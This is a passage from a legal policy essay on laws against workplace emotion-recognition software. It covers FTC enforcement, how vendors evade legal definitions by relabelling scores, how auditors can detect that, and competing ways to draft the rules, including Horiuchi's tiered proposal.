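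Deception law works differently from the laws above. An honest seller of "frustrated 0.82", with good evidence and a frank notice, deceives nobody, but Californian employers may still be unable to use the product lawfully. An honest seller of version A faces little risk under deception law. The FTC's main power here, over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", also covers unfairness, but the FTC must show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

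The FTC's 2023 policy statement on biometric information covers technologies said to infer personality, aptitude or demeanour, and warns against unsupported claims about their accuracy. Since the change of administration, the agency's enforcement has concentrated on plainly false claims. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate when, according to the agency, tests showed 53% accuracy on general text. That December it withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce fake reviews. The Rytr case had rested on what customers might do with the product, so the withdrawal helps vendors who argue that customers are responsible for misuse. A vendor who exaggerates what its own scores show could still face a case like Workado's.

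### Whether federal policy displaces the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called onerous state AI laws. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. It also directed the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with existing federal law.

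The theory about truthful outputs does not fit the emotion laws well. AB 1883 forbids an employer to seek information about emotions, whether true or false, and does not require anyone to change an output such as "frustrated 0.82". The Illinois therapy law regulates a licensed profession, which states have done for well over a century. State lie-detector laws are safer still, because the 1988 Act expressly preserves stricter state laws.

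When Newsom signed AB 1883, he criticised Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal AI rules, ABC News reports. WilmerHale notes that company executives were meeting the president around the same time to endorse industry self-regulation. A voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies does not override a state statute, so Californian employers should prepare for the ban to apply in January.

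## Definitional evasion and ways to draft against it

Each of these laws covers only some affect-detection products, so a company can save money by keeping its product outside a law's definitions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs.

Definitional evasion means changing a system's description or design so that it falls outside a legal definition while serving the same function. Suppose the maker of version C, which outputs "frustrated 0.82", learns that employers in the EU are no longer allowed to use it. If the maker drops the model and sells only version A's pitch and loudness figures, it has complied, whatever its motive. If it keeps the model and renames the output "vocal tension", the breach is harder to notice, but the maker has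 not complied because the system's purpose is still to infer an emotion from a voice.

The maker could also switch to transcripts, which would take the tool outside the workplace ban as the European Commission interprets it. But the supervisor would still receive a frustration score for every agent, so this too is definitional evasion, although it may be lawful.

Yew and colleagues call such conduct "avoision", which falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They count a strategy as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against its intent and makes economic sense. The transcript score meets all three conditions if the Commission is right about the ban. The renamed model isn't avoision because it doesn't comply with the letter of the law. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act so far, so they rely mostly on examples from older areas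 of law.

### What tax and company law teach

The best-studied examples come from tax and accounting. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and on joint research with Christopher Whelan. People who receive a tax bill may pay willingly, pay grudgingly or hide the money. Those who can afford it may instead have lawyers repackage their affairs so that the tax no longer applies, which McBarnet calls "creative compliance".

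A law that banned scores for anger, sadness and fear would invite companies to sell scores for "vocal tension" instead. British financial firms avoided national insurance contributions in a similar way. Employers owed contributions on salaries but not on shares, so the firms paid large bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, firms paid in fine wine, which is easy to sell but isn't traded on one.

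Broader wording helps only for a while. Under the UK's Companies Act 1985, a parent company had to include a subsidiary's debts in its accounts if it owned more than half of the equity or controlled the composition of the board. Companies avoided both tests with the "orphan subsidiary". The parent held half the shares and appointed half the directors, its bank held the other shares and appointed the other directors, and the parent's directors had two votes each. In 1989 Parliament replaced the tests with a deliberately open one, based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded by forming 50–50 joint ventures and arguing that neither partner exercised control.

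McBarnet also describes how broad principles turn back into detailed rules. Britain's accounting regulator spent nine years on a standard requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions. Companies demanded guidance, which led to detailed examples that some readers then treated as rules. The European Commission's example of a broadcaster counting its presenters' smiles could have the same effect, because a maker can design a product to resemble the example, or at least write the manual that way.

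Regulators may also hesitate to use a broad power. A British review panel set up in 1991 could reject accounts that followed the rules but gave a misleading picture, but in its first ten years it never used this power against creative compliance. Winning a case can also backfire. In 1981, prosecutors won convictions against directors who had included a company in their group accounts before fully acquiring it, and other companies then cited the case as a reason to keep orphan subsidiaries out of their own group accounts. Similarly, if an authority wins a case against the maker of a product that measures vocal tension because its brochure mentioned frustration, other makers will learn to edit their brochures.

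McBarnet concludes that no change in the law will be enough unless companies and their advisers change their attitude to it. A drafter can't do much about attitudes, but can make a rule depend on facts that are harder to change than the name of a practice.

### Telling a redesign from a new label

The hardest of these facts to change is the training target. If the developer fitted the new score to people's ratings of frustration, it is the old score. An auditor who distrusts the documentation can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare how they rank the agents. A standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

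ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. If the new version ranks five agents as before but swaps the last two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the maker has changed only the name, ρ is exactly 1.

A high correlation between the new score and the old model's doesn't prove evasion. Frustrated people often speak louder, so a score that measured only loudness would rank agents much as the old model did. The auditor should pick recordings where loudness and frustration don't match, such as a cheerful agent shouting over a noisy office and a quiet agent whom listeners describe as frustrated. If the new score is high for the quiet agent and low for the cheerful one, the maker is still predicting frustration.

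The interface is easier to inspect. If the new screen still turns red at a score of 0.8 and suggests a break to cool off, as the old one did, supervisors will read the new score as they read the old one. An auditor can learn just as much by comparing sales material from before and after the change. A maker who promises existing customers that their reports will remain comparable with last year's is telling them that the product still measures the same thing.

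Sales material can also misstate what a product is for. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that companies already sell software for spying on partners as a tool for tracking children. They expected the draft Act's ban on manipulative systems to have little effect because it depended on intent, which few vendors would admit, and because vendors could sell general systems for customers to reconfigure. The final Act relies on intended purpose, which raises a similar problem for emotion inference.

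How users treat the output is therefore an important check on how the maker describes it. If supervisors cite the new score when discussing an agent's attitude, they are treating it as evidence of a feeling. Customers who bought the tool to find frustrated agents should notice and complain if it no longer finds them, so a redesign that draws no complaints is suspect. But users' conduct is better evidence about the employer than about the maker, whose pitch report may be honest.

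### Four ways to define the rule

Suppose a legislature wants to stop employers from scoring how their staff feel, and to leave other tools alone. It could define the forbidden practice by its input, its output, its purpose or its use:

- **Input:** an employer may not use software that analyses an employee's face, voice or body.
- **Output:** an employer may not use software that labels an employee with an emotion.
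- **Purpose:** an employer may not use software that its maker intends for inferring employees' emotions.
- **Use:** an employer may not treat software's output as evidence of an employee's feelings when deciding on pay, discipline or promotion.

Five cases can test these rules. A broadcaster counts its presenters' smiles because viewers like them. A call centre ranks its agents using version B, which its maker trained on ratings of frustration and which outputs scores such as "vocal tension 0.8". Another call centre infers each agent's mood from transcripts and stores the scores, but has not yet acted on them. A camera in a lorry sounds an alarm when the driver's eyelids droop. A blind employee wears glasses that tell her when a colleague looks annoyed. The legislature wants the rules to cover only version B and the transcript score.

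| Product | Should the rule cover it? | Input | Output | Purpose | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile counter | No | Wrongly covers | Right | Right | Right |
| Version B | Yes | Right | Wrongly misses | Misses if the documents avoid emotion | Right, if someone can prove the use |
| Transcript mood score | Yes | Wrongly misses | Right | Right | Misses until a decision |
| Fatigue alarm | No | Wrongly covers | Right | Right | Right |
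| Accessibility aid | No | Wrongly covers | Wrongly covers | Wrongly covers | Right |

The input rule classifies only version B correctly. It is easy to enforce because an inspector can see a camera or microphone, and renaming the output doesn't exempt a product. But the rule also penalises makers whose products really do only measure signals, and a maker can avoid it by switching to text. Input rules also tend to have exemptions that make them ineffective, such as the one for mathematical representations that the Future of Privacy Forum has described.

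An output rule leaves out most of the systems it shouldn't cover, but it is the easiest to evade by relabelling. The legislature could extend it from "emotion" to "mental state", as Illinois did for therapy. The rule would then be more likely to cover version B, but it could also cover a driver alarm that reports loss of attention.

A purpose rule covers version B only if the maker's documents reveal the forbidden purpose, and a maker can split the product into two programs so that neither program's documents state it. The rule also covers the glasses, because their purpose is plainly to infer annoyance. An exemption for assistive tools would fix that, but some makers of monitoring software would then describe their products as assistive.

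The use rule makes the fewest mistakes here, but it does not bind the maker, and it applies only once someone makes a decision that it covers. Before then, a manager may browse the stored mood scores for a year, and a later employer may buy them. An employer can also argue that it marked an agent down for voice quality, not frustration, and internal messages or training manuals may be the only evidence against this.

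Combining rules can narrow a law's coverage. The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition requires both a purpose and biometric input, so it excludes any system that lacks one of them. A law that required either one would cover more systems, including the smile counter and the fatigue alarm.

### Horiuchi's proposal

Horiuchi tries to escape this trade-off by separating coverage from its consequences. A broad trigger decides whether a system is covered at all, and a series of questions then decides how strict the duties are. A system is covered if it meets three conditions:

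1. Technology produces or materially shapes a score, label, ranking or other representation, or the operator has configured it to do so.
2. Someone presents or treats the result as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, attends, intends or decides, or of a related psychological trait.
3. The result relates to a person whom someone could reasonably identify.

On the second condition, Horiuchi writes that "the provider's label cannot defeat it". A regulator can establish that the condition is met from a system's design, documentation, interface, instructions or actual use. An output called "engagement" or "risk" still meets it if the output functions as evidence of a mental state. A measurement does not meet the condition merely because it correlates with a mental state, so a heart-rate report falls outside it until someone turns the report into a statement about anxiety, attention or mood.

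In the call centre example, the trigger covers version C and a version B trained on frustration ratings. It covers version A only if the call centre treats its output as evidence of feelings, for example by instructing supervisors to read a rise in pitch as frustration. Horiuchi excludes "unaided human interpretation", so a supervisor who hears an angry voice is not covered. A supervisor who looks at the pitch report and privately takes it as a sign of anger is a borderline case, because the software helped but nobody assigned that meaning to its output.

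Coverage does not depend on whether the score comes from a brain signal, a voice or a text. Horiuchi tests this with the two employers, one of which scores emotional instability from neural signals and the other from an applicant's writing. The scores, their accuracy, the decision and the retention period are the same. Both scores fall into the strictest of the three tiers of permitted practices because both employers use them to make a hiring decision. Three variants then add an invasive sensor, a device closely integrated with the body, or a system that can act on its own readings. Each adds duties within that tier, so neural data can still receive extra protection where the technology is more intrusive.

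After establishing that the rules apply, a regulator asks six more questions about interventions without consent, secrecy, major decisions, the consequences of refusing, intrusive conditions such as continuous monitoring, and serious errors that are hard to reverse.

| Category | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No stricter condition applies | A plain account of what the score means and its limits, notice, deletion |
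| Tier 2 | Invasive sensors, continuous monitoring or vulnerable people | Tests across groups, explicit and renewable permission, a way to pause |
| Tier 3 | Major decisions, costly refusal or serious errors that are hard to reverse | Independent review and validation for the actual use; for major decisions, a human reviewer free to reject the score |
| Presumptive prohibition | Automatic intervention without consent that materially affects a person, or certain secret or coerced inferences | A ban with narrow exceptions |

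The second route to prohibition applies only if the inference concerns a "core attribute", such as mental health or political commitment, and someone uses it for a major decision or for manipulation. Frustration on a call is probably a momentary reaction, which Horiuchi does not count as a core attribute. The call centre's ranking would therefore fall into Tier 3 and be permitted, although the EU and California ban it. Those bans would remain, because Horiuchi says the scheme should not weaken stricter laws. A "burnout risk" score that agents cannot refuse and that managers use for dismissals would be presumptively prohibited, because it concerns mental health.

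The transcript mood score also falls into Tier 3 if agents would lose their jobs by refusing it, even before anyone acts on the score. The glasses are covered but not banned, and belong in Tier 1, or in Tier 2 if they monitor colleagues continuously. The smile counter and an alarm that reports only drooping eyelids fall outside the scheme. Horiuchi's scheme avoids the main mistakes of all four drafting strategies, but its procedure needs a competent regulator.

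It also depends on judgments that are hard to predict. A score for emotional instability might count as a core attribute, because Horiuchi includes personality assessments that reveal a vulnerability. If the applicant would lose the job by refusing the assessment, both employers in the matched example arguably belong in the prohibited category rather than Tier 3. Horiuchi calls the thresholds provisional legal design and has not tested them empirically.

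Horiuchi's proposal builds on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, adopted on 11 November 2025. According to Horiuchi, under paragraph 17 states should apply the same ethical principles to neural, indirect neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. Paragraph 83 recommends tiered, risk-based rules. Paragraphs 85 and 86 concern safeguards, for example against companies that require people to give up such data to use a service. The recommendation isn't binding and leaves open when a system is covered, who must comply and what remedies people have. Horiuchi's trigger and tiers are one attempt to fill those gaps.

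### Regulating harm, and checking what companies claim

A more radical answer would be to stop defining kinds of data. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that privacy laws are fundamentally mistaken to rely on the nature of data, partly because inference makes practically all personal data sensitive. He argues that protection should instead be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and sharing the data.

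Under this approach, an employer would gain little by describing emotion inference as measurement, because an agent who loses a bonus over "pitch up 22%" suffers the same loss as one marked "frustrated". The approach would also treat the fatigue alarm and the accessibility aid more sensibly than an input rule does.

Harm can be hard to prove under a rule based on risk. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft AI Act's ban on manipulation partly because it required likely physical or psychological harm, although harm can build up without any single event crossing a threshold. A year of mood scores may make an agent guarded and anxious without costing her any money. Horiuchi regards a rule limited to activities and uses as the most serious alternative, but would keep duties at earlier stages because scores can circulate before anyone makes a decision. A rule based on risk could include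 such duties if it treated storing and selling mood scores as risky in themselves, but it would then need to define a mood score.

Any of these rules also needs someone to check companies' claims. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, criticises the AI Act for relying on providers' own assessments. A provider that concludes that its system falls under the Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks can sell it without waiting for an authority to agree. The public database does not include the provider's assessment, and authorities may lack the staff to check many assessments. Profiling usually rules out this exemption for affect detection, so Wachter's criticism applies more strongly to a maker that decides on its own that "vocal tension" isn't emotion recognition.

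Wachter proposes independent assessments and external audits, and would ban emotion detection widely, starting with immigration and criminal justice. Audits address relabelling directly, particularly if the auditor can demand to know what the model was trained to predict and can run earlier versions of it. A wider ban alone would remove disputes about whether a place is a workplace, but it would not directly address relabelling and would increase the incentive to argue that a score does not describe an emotion.

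### Objections to a broad rule

A rule that ignores labels and input types could cover a great deal of ordinary software, such as chatbots that apologise when a user seems annoyed and help desks that sort complaints by urgency. Developers might need legal advice for every program that responds to people. Blueskeye's *What does the EU AI Act mean for Affective Computing*, a commentary by a company that sells such technology, objects that emotion is itself a physical state, so even the Act's exclusion of physical states has no clear boundary.

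Horiuchi replies that the trigger excludes text prediction that assigns no mental state to a person, personalisation based only on expressed choices or observed conduct, and aggregate research that nobody applies to individuals. A spelling assistant is not covered unless someone turns its records into a personality or depression profile. This answers much of the objection, but a chatbot that adjusts its tone because it estimates that the user is frustrated is still covered, though usually only in Tier 1. Millions of small interactions would then need a notice that few people would read, so a legislature might reasonably exempt estimates that the system uses only to choose its next reply and then discards.

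Legal certainty is a harder problem, because a functional test makes a product's status depend partly on what customers do with it. The maker cannot know this before the sale, yet could face a large fine. Critics of Britain's anti-avoidance principles complained that they were vague, retrospective and open to arbitrary use, and affect-detection companies make similar complaints about the AI Act. Blueskeye argues that something is wrong with a definition that needs so many examples, and that excluding smiles and frowns unless someone uses them to infer emotions "just creates more loopholes". Regulators want clarity too. *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* (Werner, 2025) describes a Dutch data protection authority report on public feedback about the workplace ban.

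More official examples would help honest companies, but they would also help companies trying to get around the rule, as McBarnet found in accounting. McStay and Bakir (2025) consider the AI Act's definition reductive and ask, in *Soft law for unintentional empathy*, whether non-binding ethical standards could supply more detail. Such standards are easier to revise than a statute, but a company set on evasion can ignore them.

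A better reply is a safe harbour that depends on facts the maker controls. The law could exempt a program that reports pitch, loudness or a count of smiles if the developer used no emotion ratings to build or test it and promises customers nothing about mood. The maker can check both conditions before selling the product, while the employer is responsible for how it uses it. Companies would design products to fit this exemption, but they would have to remove the emotion model, which is the purpose of the law.

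Compliance costs could keep useful safety and assistive tools off the market even if nobody intends to ban them. A small company that makes glasses for blind people may not be able to pay for validation studies and legal advice. Horiuchi's scheme would also cover a driver alarm that claims to detect lost attention, and could place it in Tier 3 if a missed warning might cause a fatal crash.

In comments to the Dutch authority, EPIC (2024) argues that employers don't need emotion recognition to keep tired drivers off the road, because they can limit driving hours, require breaks, and use sensors that detect steering changes or swerving. It wants the workplace ban to have no exceptions, even for medical or safety reasons, or failing that, only very narrow ones. The argument is persuasive for fatigue, although a camera may detect closing eyelids before the lorry swerves. It doesn't address the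 blind employee who relies on glasses to infer emotions that others can see.

An exemption for assistive tools could depend on where the information goes. If smart glasses show only their wearer that a colleague looks annoyed, keep no record and give the employer no access, managers cannot use them to assess anyone. An inspector can check these features more easily than a maker's claim that its product is meant to help. The colleague may still dislike the glasses, with good reason if they are often wrong, so the wearer should know their error rate.

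A law that sets out how to test, document and supervise emotion recognition may lend emotion scores credibility by suggesting that a company can produce them properly. This danger has no complete answer. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) calls the AI Act a "dangerous reversal" of the precautionary principle, because the legislature recorded serious doubts about the science and then banned the technology only in limited settings. EPIC compares emotion recognition to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and wants a ban everywhere. On this view, it makes little sense to set tiers of duties for scores that have no sound scientific basis.

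Horiuchi replies that coverage "confers neither validity nor admissibility". An applicant can challenge a score for hostility without conceding that it measures anything in her mind, and a court may have to exclude the score if nobody has validated it. This is legally correct, and leaving the scores unregulated would not make employers more sceptical of them. But a buyer may take a certificate of compliance as proof of accuracy, and a vendor has an incentive to encourage this. The law could forbid vendors to advertise compliance as evidence that a score reveals what someone feels.
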